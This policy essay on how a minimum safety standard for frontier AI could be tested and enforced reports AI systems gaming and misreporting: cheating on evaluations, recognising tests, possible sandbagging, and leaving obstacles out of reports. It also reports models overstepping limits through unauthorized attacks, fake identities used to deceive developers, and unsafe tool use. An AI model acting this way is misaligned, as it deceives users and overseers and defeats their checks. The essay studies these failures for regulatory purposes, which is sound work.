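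A legislator would also have to decide what counts as cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any shortcut that is forbidden or out of scope. In its hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. That figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's.

AISI published a very different result on the day Gray Swan launched its tracker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve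 hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of ability, since a model with a true success rate below about 78% would manage that less than one time in 20. But the test conditions made success easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that one of Windows' main defenses was off, and that no security team was watching for intruders. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. A regulator would want to know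 how large that share is before setting a threshold.

The biological tests that come closest to measuring harm have real people do laboratory work, but these tests are slow. In February 2026, the research group Active Site published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, so AI gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome. The AI group did better on most steps, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but chance could explain the difference.

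Developers had released newer models by the time Active Site published its findings. The UK government had also reported, in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Different tasks or models might explain why this differs from Active Site's findings, but a regulator would have trouble setting a limit while such basic findings disagree.

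| Test | What testers measure | How repeatable it is | Threshold | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle helmet drop | Peak acceleration of a dummy head | High, with specified equipment | 300 g | Fairly direct for blows to the head |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | Share of scenarios in which an agent cheats | Moderate, with wide error ranges | None | Plausible but unmeasured |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Whether a model takes over a network | High so far, but AISI plans to change the setup | None | Good for similar, undefended networks |
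| Active Site's trial | Share of novices who finish laboratory tasks | Unknown after one trial | None | Closer than a written test, but far short of making a weapon |

### What can distort a score

A helmet's test result hardly depends on the technician's effort, but an AI model may do much better with more time, better tools or human guidance. AISI plots progress through an earlier simulated network against the amount of text each model processed, since a score means little without that figure. It describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum, not the limit of what the models can do. A regulator could fix the amount of text used in a test, as NHTSA fixes the speed of a crash test, but criminals could let a model process more.

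Whether a developer passes or fails could also depend on the mix of tasks in the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the company's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels seem to be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

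Models may also recognize a test and behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

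This makes a low score hard to interpret. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical ability, one level below "Critical". Mowshowitz notes that its results fell slightly on the tests for "High" and rose slightly on the tests for "Critical". He worries that the model might be deliberately underperforming, but the drop could have an ordinary cause.

High scores can mislead too. A published test and its answers may end up in a model's training text, so the model may recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. An agent can also find the answer during the test, which NIST, the federal standards institute, calls "solution contamination". NIST's staff manually confirmed the cases they reported but acknowledged that their search could have missed others. AISI found cheating in all its capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a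 model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task.

Secret tests would reduce the leaks, but they are hard to combine with self-certification. After *Chrysler*, a carmaker can expect a test that it can repeat before it sells anything, which an AI developer couldn't do with a secret test. A regulator could publish the method and some practice tasks, then write new tasks for each official test, but it would have to show that every set was equally hard.

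Testers also discover problems too late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI said that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. Its evidence included a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal coding work. Twenty-five days after the release, AISI reported that in its own simulations the model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026).

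The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better outside one. Robert Kirk, who leads the AISI team, was still concerned because the model was uncertain and attacked some targets it had identified as real. OpenAI and AISI could both be right, since they tested different situations. But under a safety floor, the same model might pass OpenAI's test and fail AISI's.

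### Three million clean runs

By the rule of three, a tester who wants to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses needs about three million independent runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

OpenAI's simulation was therefore much too small for that purpose. Even a perfect result on 54,000 tasks would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 18,000. If customers ran ten million similar tasks a day, that rate could mean more than 500 failures daily. Three million runs would cost $30,000 at a cent each, but about $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs. The developer would also need to repeat the runs after any change that might affect the result.

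The lack of independence between test runs is an even bigger problem than cost. Gray Swan could run its 25 scenarios three million times and learn very little about situations it hadn't thought of. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of everything agents encounter, and a model never cheated in any of them, the model could still cheat in up to about 11% of situations.

Test prompts aren't a random sample of the requests a model will receive, and no tester can easily get one. People give a more capable model jobs they wouldn't have given the last one, so records of past use are an incomplete guide to future use. Attackers look for the rare request that gets past a model's safeguards, then repeat it. A model that fails once in a million ordinary requests could fail almost every time for someone who has found the right wording.

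### Process rules, safety cases and ability limits

Drug factories have a similar sampling problem. If 1% of the bottles in a batch are contaminated, a technician who tests 20 bottles will find no contamination 82% of the time. So the FDA's manufacturing rules require companies to follow written procedures, show that a process works reliably, keep records and investigate failures.

A process standard could work for containing AI models during testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's frontier models without live internet access, isolating them behind several barriers, and having teams of its strongest models try to break out. An inspector could check each of those steps. But nobody knows a training process that reliably produces a trustworthy model, whereas chemists know a good deal about which processes produce a clean drug. Process rules will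 therefore probably do more to contain a model than to determine what it tries to do.

A developer could instead write a safety case, as the SELF DRIVE Act would require for driverless cars. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments specific to a given context. Britain introduced them for offshore oil and gas platforms after 167 people died on Piper Alpha in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested them as one way for AI developers to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

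Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer, has to show that its model won't help an amateur make a pathogen. It could cite tests showing that the model doesn't know enough. If the model does know enough, Calder could cite the results of attempts to get past the safeguards, along with evidence that Calder catches persistent attackers in time. A reviewer can then challenge each step, and the decision doesn't depend on one score.

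The obvious danger is that Calder wants a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case needs a skeptical reader, in government or at an independent verification organization, with the time and expertise to reject it.

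AI safety cases are also at an early stage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

A third approach sets limits based on what a model can do rather than on how well it behaves. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. This approach suits the available tests much better, because a dozen runs can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, while millions might not establish that it will never misuse that ability.

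The thresholds are still matters of judgment. OpenAI defines one route to "Critical" cyber ability as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, which leaves room for argument about "many" and "hardened". In August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and expanded its testing of safeguards. A rule that treats uncertainty as a reason for caution is sensible, because otherwise a developer could benefit from weak testing. But an ability threshold only determines when a developer needs safeguards, so somebody must still decide how good those safeguards have to be.

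In late November OpenAI proposed that leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new ability threshold. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI Is Ready to Give Up Superintelligence if Humanity Cannot Control It*, the company suggested measuring progress with perplexity combined with other tests. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is objective and easy to repeat but only distantly related to any particular harm. OpenAI accepted that intelligence scores alone can't show whether people can control a model.

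### The release that OpenAI canceled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it remains hard to encourage persistence while keeping an agent within its limits.

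OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a developer can hold a model to a minimum standard. The tests were informative enough for the company to act on, and it did so just before its developer conference, with some users promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make such a choice, because competitors have strong reasons to release models that OpenAI would hold back.

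OpenAI didn't publish a numerical threshold with the announcement, so outsiders couldn't tell how far the model fell short or whether the company had set the threshold before seeing the results. OpenAI said its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The newer model's fault may have been milder, or OpenAI may have weighed it against improvements elsewhere. With a published threshold, outsiders could tell whether the model had improved enough to pass or OpenAI had changed the threshold.

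Shelving the release didn't end the risk either, since OpenAI kept developing the underlying model.

### Whether regulation improves tests

Some people would wait for better tests before regulating, while others think good tests won't arrive until regulators demand them. The history of cars and drugs gives the second group a strong argument. After a court rejected NHTSA's old crash dummy, the agency adopted a precisely specified one developed by General Motors because it couldn't otherwise enforce its airbag standard. Drug companies had much less reason to run large controlled trials before Congress required them to prove that a drug worked to get it approved. Requiring AI developers to pass a test would also give them a reason to check whether the test is any good.

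But a legal requirement doesn't always produce a test, or a good one. The FDA finished almost none of the device standards that Congress ordered in 1976, and the first airbag test led manufacturers to protect a man-sized dummy in ways that put children at greater risk. AI tests can also go out of date before a rule takes effect. If Congress had made Zero Energy its measure of dangerous hacking ability in early 2026, it would have chosen a test that two models passed that year, though none was expected to. A pass mark might also encourage developers to train for the test, making the score less useful as a warning.

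AI testing has improved quickly without a federal pass mark, but private demand may not produce every kind of evidence. Customers will pay to learn which agent cheats least on the customers' own tasks, but they have less reason to pay for research on how a laboratory score relates to the chance of an epidemic, and a developer might prefer not to know. Crash researchers could link dummy measurements to injuries partly because officials had recorded thousands of real crashes, whereas AI researchers have far fewer incidents to study. Requiring developers to report incidents together with the test results of the models involved would begin to give researchers similar data, even before anyone could justify a pass mark.

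## Who could write and enforce an AI floor

Someone would have to collect those incident reports, choose a pass mark and act against a developer that missed it. No federal agency clearly has the power to do all three for frontier models.

### What the government can do now

Several agencies have authority over part of the problem. The FDA can regulate a model inside a medical product, and NHTSA can order a recall of a car that a model drives. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could probably sue a developer for breaking a published safety promise. The Commerce Department can use export controls, as it did against Anthropic. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, that made developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

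None of these powers lets an agency decide how safe a general-purpose model must be. The CPSC can set standards for consumer products in general, but its statute defines a consumer product as an "article", and a judge might well doubt that a model running on a remote server is an article.

The closest thing to an AI regulator is CAISI, the testing unit inside NIST. According to NIST's web page under the unit's new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It can't make a developer hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. The June order gave the classified cyber benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rather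 than to CAISI.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline. The test results apparently had little influence on the decision, which White House aides, cabinet secretaries and business leaders fought over among themselves.

The White House has also kept a tight hold on the center. In April it removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its findings. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) records an objection from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, who argued that published tests help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. (NIST's page does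 list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the halt may not have covered everything.)

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more attention and money, but it would also make an awkward test result easier to hide.

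The House Science Committee voted in June for a bill that would write the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to Transformer, the bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A draft from the committee (2026) would let the commerce secretary study whether the center should become a separate agency with more authority, but the bill wouldn't make it a regulator.

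Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, went further. The center would have licensed IVOs and could have paid experts as much as the vice president earns. But the draft also barred every level of government from using information that a company gave the center "to regulate an activity of such entity". Companies share more when they don't fear punishment. However, the center also had to refer problems found in audits to the attorney general, and a developer could have argued that the bar forbade these referrals.

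### Thirty people

| Agency | Annual budget | Staff | Can it set binding safety rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | $7.07 billion (fiscal 2026) | About 4,000 in its food program alone | Yes |
| NHTSA | $1.45 billion (fiscal 2026) | 590 | Yes |
| CPSC | $135 million (fiscal 2027 request) | 459 | Yes |
| CAISI | $10 million to $15 million | About 30 (May 2026) | No |

The FDA's total comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*, and the count of food staff from FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026*. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026) shows that NHTSA lost 23% of its staff in a year and that the administration wants to cut its staff further, to 544. A large part of NHTSA's money goes to the states as highway safety grants. The CPSC figures come from Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget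 Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026).

Estimates of CAISI's budget differ because the center gets $10 million a year from Congress and, according to Transformer, a $10 million loan spread over two years, which would bring the total to $15 million a year. IFP, a think tank, considers $15 million too little for the work the administration has already assigned to CAISI. At $168 a run, as in the Zero Energy tests, $15 million would buy about 89,000 runs, far short of the three million needed to show that a model fails less than once in a million.

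An AI regulator wouldn't need to be as large as the FDA, which oversees thousands of companies, because only a handful of developers train frontier models. The British government's AISI is a more useful comparison. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. In their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Neither body has regulatory powers, so money and skilled staff can achieve a good deal without them. But an agency that had to defend its findings in court would also need lawyers, economists and inspectors, and the companies it oversaw could outbid it for nearly any of its technical staff.

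### Rules that take longer than models last

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how long 16 rules had taken to write. The average was about four years, and the slowest took nearly 14. A later study by the same office found that OSHA's safety and health standards took more than seven years on average.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At one release every two months, a developer would put out 24 models in the four years an agency takes to write an average rule. *Out of Control* estimates that a model typically lasts 10 to 15 months before it is replaced.

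The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for the first rules. Deadlines help, but agencies often miss them. In 2008 Congress gave NHTSA three years to write a standard for what drivers can see behind a car. The agency took six, and the rule, which in practice required backup cameras, didn't apply to every new car until 2018. The cameras already existed, and the test was much simpler than anything an AI regulator would have to design. A new Under Secretary would have to hire staff and write three sets of rules in a sixth of the time Congress gave NHTSA.

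A court could also throw out a rushed AI standard. The carmakers won the *Chrysler* case because NHTSA had adopted a test before it was ready.

ARI's blueprint would have the regulator revise its standards on a fixed cycle, but it doesn't specify the cycle's length. *State Farm* requires evidence and reasons for each revision, so a yearly cycle would keep the agency writing rules almost continuously. The blueprint partly makes up for this by having developers report much faster than the agency could change a rule. They would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and within four business days of any major change. ARI borrowed both deadlines from the reports that public companies file for investors. Both ARI and the FRONTIER Act rely on emergency orders for urgent dangers.

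It might be better to put the slow-changing duties in rules and the fast-changing tests in a list that the agency can update. A rule could require a developer to show that its safeguards withstand the best publicly known attacks, and the agency could update the list of attacks every month. The developer would know its duty in advance, though not every test it would face. A court might still object if an update in effect created a new duty without public comment.

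### Who pays the verifier

The FRONTIER Act would have each of the largest developers hire its own IVO. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a very similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Each factory there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution and report it to the state.

The economists randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to different rules for two years. They chose the auditors for those factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers returned to some factories unannounced to repeat the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

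Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then polluted less, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. AI verifiers may also care more about their reputations than the Gujarat auditors did, since the public will read about their mistakes. Still, a gap between 7% and 59% is a strong reason not to let developers choose and pay their own verifiers without some check.

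ARI's blueprint includes much of the Gujarat remedy, with a central fund and government-assigned verifiers, and would also require verifiers to rotate. Its cap on the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer is harder to apply in such a small market. If five developers each paid a verifier the same amount, each would supply 20% of its revenue, so the verifier could not meet a 10% cap without other work.

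The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney and compare the readings, but an IVO's judgment that safeguards are "adequate" is an opinion, and a second IVO could disagree in good faith. The government could at least rerun the IVO's tests, which is a good reason for it to keep its own testers.

Government regulation doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest, because companies often pay for their regulators too. National Law Review reports that industry fees cover nearly 51% of the FDA's budget for fiscal 2026, a record. But a drug company pays the FDA whether or not its drug wins approval, and it can't take its application to a friendlier agency.

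### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

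METR soon criticized its host, finding in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up. METR published its own estimate of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic may have been right about that, but readers had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, whereas a government examiner with access to the same evidence could check it.

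Banks can't refuse federal examination, but Anthropic and OpenAI allow outside evaluations voluntarily, and no federal law requires them to keep doing so or to fix the problems evaluators find. The White House accord has the same weakness, since each company hires its own auditor. A Reuters report in The Standard says a committee of each company's board will aim to meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance, but the administration hasn't said how it will check compliance itself.

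### Judges no longer defer

For 40 years, federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when it held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The case arose after a federal agency required herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for observers who monitored their catch, although the statute didn't clearly say that those boats had to pay.

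This makes it risky for an existing agency to stretch an old law to cover AI, and for Congress to write a new one vaguely. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its present definitions of "imminent" and "substantial modification", a judge might consider the Under Secretary's reading of these terms but wouldn't have to follow it. Developers could spend years not knowing which changes to a model required a new report.

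Congress can still leave a decision to an agency if it says so clearly. The Court gave two examples: a statute that tells an agency to define a term, and one that uses a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". An AI law could expressly authorize the agency to define a substantial modification and to update the definition. A judge would then ask whether the agency had stayed within its authority and explained its choice, not whether the judge would have chosen the same definition.

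### Commissioners the president can fire

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by putting a commission in charge and letting the president remove its members only for serious failings. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled a 1935 precedent and reasoned that anyone who exercises the president's power must answer to the president. An agency exercises that power when it writes binding rules for companies, decides cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf.

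An AI safety commission would do all of these things, so the president could probably fire its members at will. The decision covers only the FTC, but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Trump has also fired Democratic members of other agencies, including those that police unsafe products.

On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". ARI models its government examiners on the Fed's, but a new AI agency would have no such tradition, so its examiners could copy the Fed's methods and still lack its independence.

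The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a quorum, or more than a bare majority of votes, before an agency acts. Congress would probably need both, because without a quorum rule, a president who can fire dissenting members could reach the required majority by emptying their seats. But these rules may leave an agency unable to act at all. The CPSC has a quorum rule, and for about a year it had to rely on one man's disputed authority.

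The standards may be easier to protect than the people who write them. A president can fire an AI commissioner immediately, but under *State Farm*, repealing a standard takes a new rulemaking and good reasons. If Congress wrote the most important minimum standards into the statute, a president couldn't repeal them, though officials could still decline to enforce them.

### Is approving a model censorship?

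*Out of Control* argues that drug-style approval for AI would amount to a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone hears it. American courts nearly always reject prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made cinemas get a censorship board's permission before showing a film. It held that such a board must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge.

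Computer code can count as speech too. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon requiring an export license. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it has no binding force. A developer fighting export controls on a model would still cite the opinion.

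The usual reply is that the government may regulate a program's function even though it may not censor the ideas the program expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had published a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Another appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock the discs and not any idea it expressed.

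That reply works well for a model that breaks into computer networks, since the harm comes from its actions. It is weaker for a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, because the model only supplies text that a person has to act on. Even there, the government's interest in stopping mass murder is about as strong as an interest can be. The reply is weakest for "harmful manipulation", one of the five risks ARI's standards would cover, because an official who decides whether a model is too persuasive about politics is doing something uncomfortably close to what Maryland's film board did.

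Procedure also matters. ARI's 72-hour emergency orders, which the government could extend only by going to court, are much closer to the procedure *Freedman* required than the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders. No appeals court has decided how far the First Amendment protects a model's output, so a cautious Congress would design the floor to hold up if that output is protected.

### Large companies and small ones

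A safety rule can help some of the companies it restricts. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that the FDA's stricter rules after 1962 badly hurt research productivity at small drug companies. The largest companies suffered much less, and gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

Many compliance costs are no lower for small companies. If audits, tests and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.4% of it on compliance, and one with $50 million spends 40%. *Out of Control* predicts that such costs will put startups, university laboratories and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

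Size thresholds remove much of this problem. Under the June draft, a company with $50 million or less in annual revenue wasn't a frontier developer, and only companies with revenue above $500 million had to publish a framework. But a revenue test misses a rich laboratory with nothing to sell yet, a concern King raised about the FRONTIER Act. ARI's test of $100 million in yearly training costs is better, because a company that can spend that much on training can also afford to have someone check the result.

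Thresholds do less to prevent regulatory capture, and may make it more likely. A regulator that oversees five or six rich companies will depend on them for information and for most of the people who understand the technology. Leaving decisions to the White House wouldn't solve this, since business leaders had plenty of influence over the Fable decision even without an agency to capture. Separating regulation from promotion would help. Congress did this for nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. CAISI currently tests American models and also represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

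ARI would rotate examiners and restrict moves between the regulator and the companies. Those restrictions need care, because a ban strict enough to rule out every conflict of interest could leave the regulator with few qualified people. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, for example, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.
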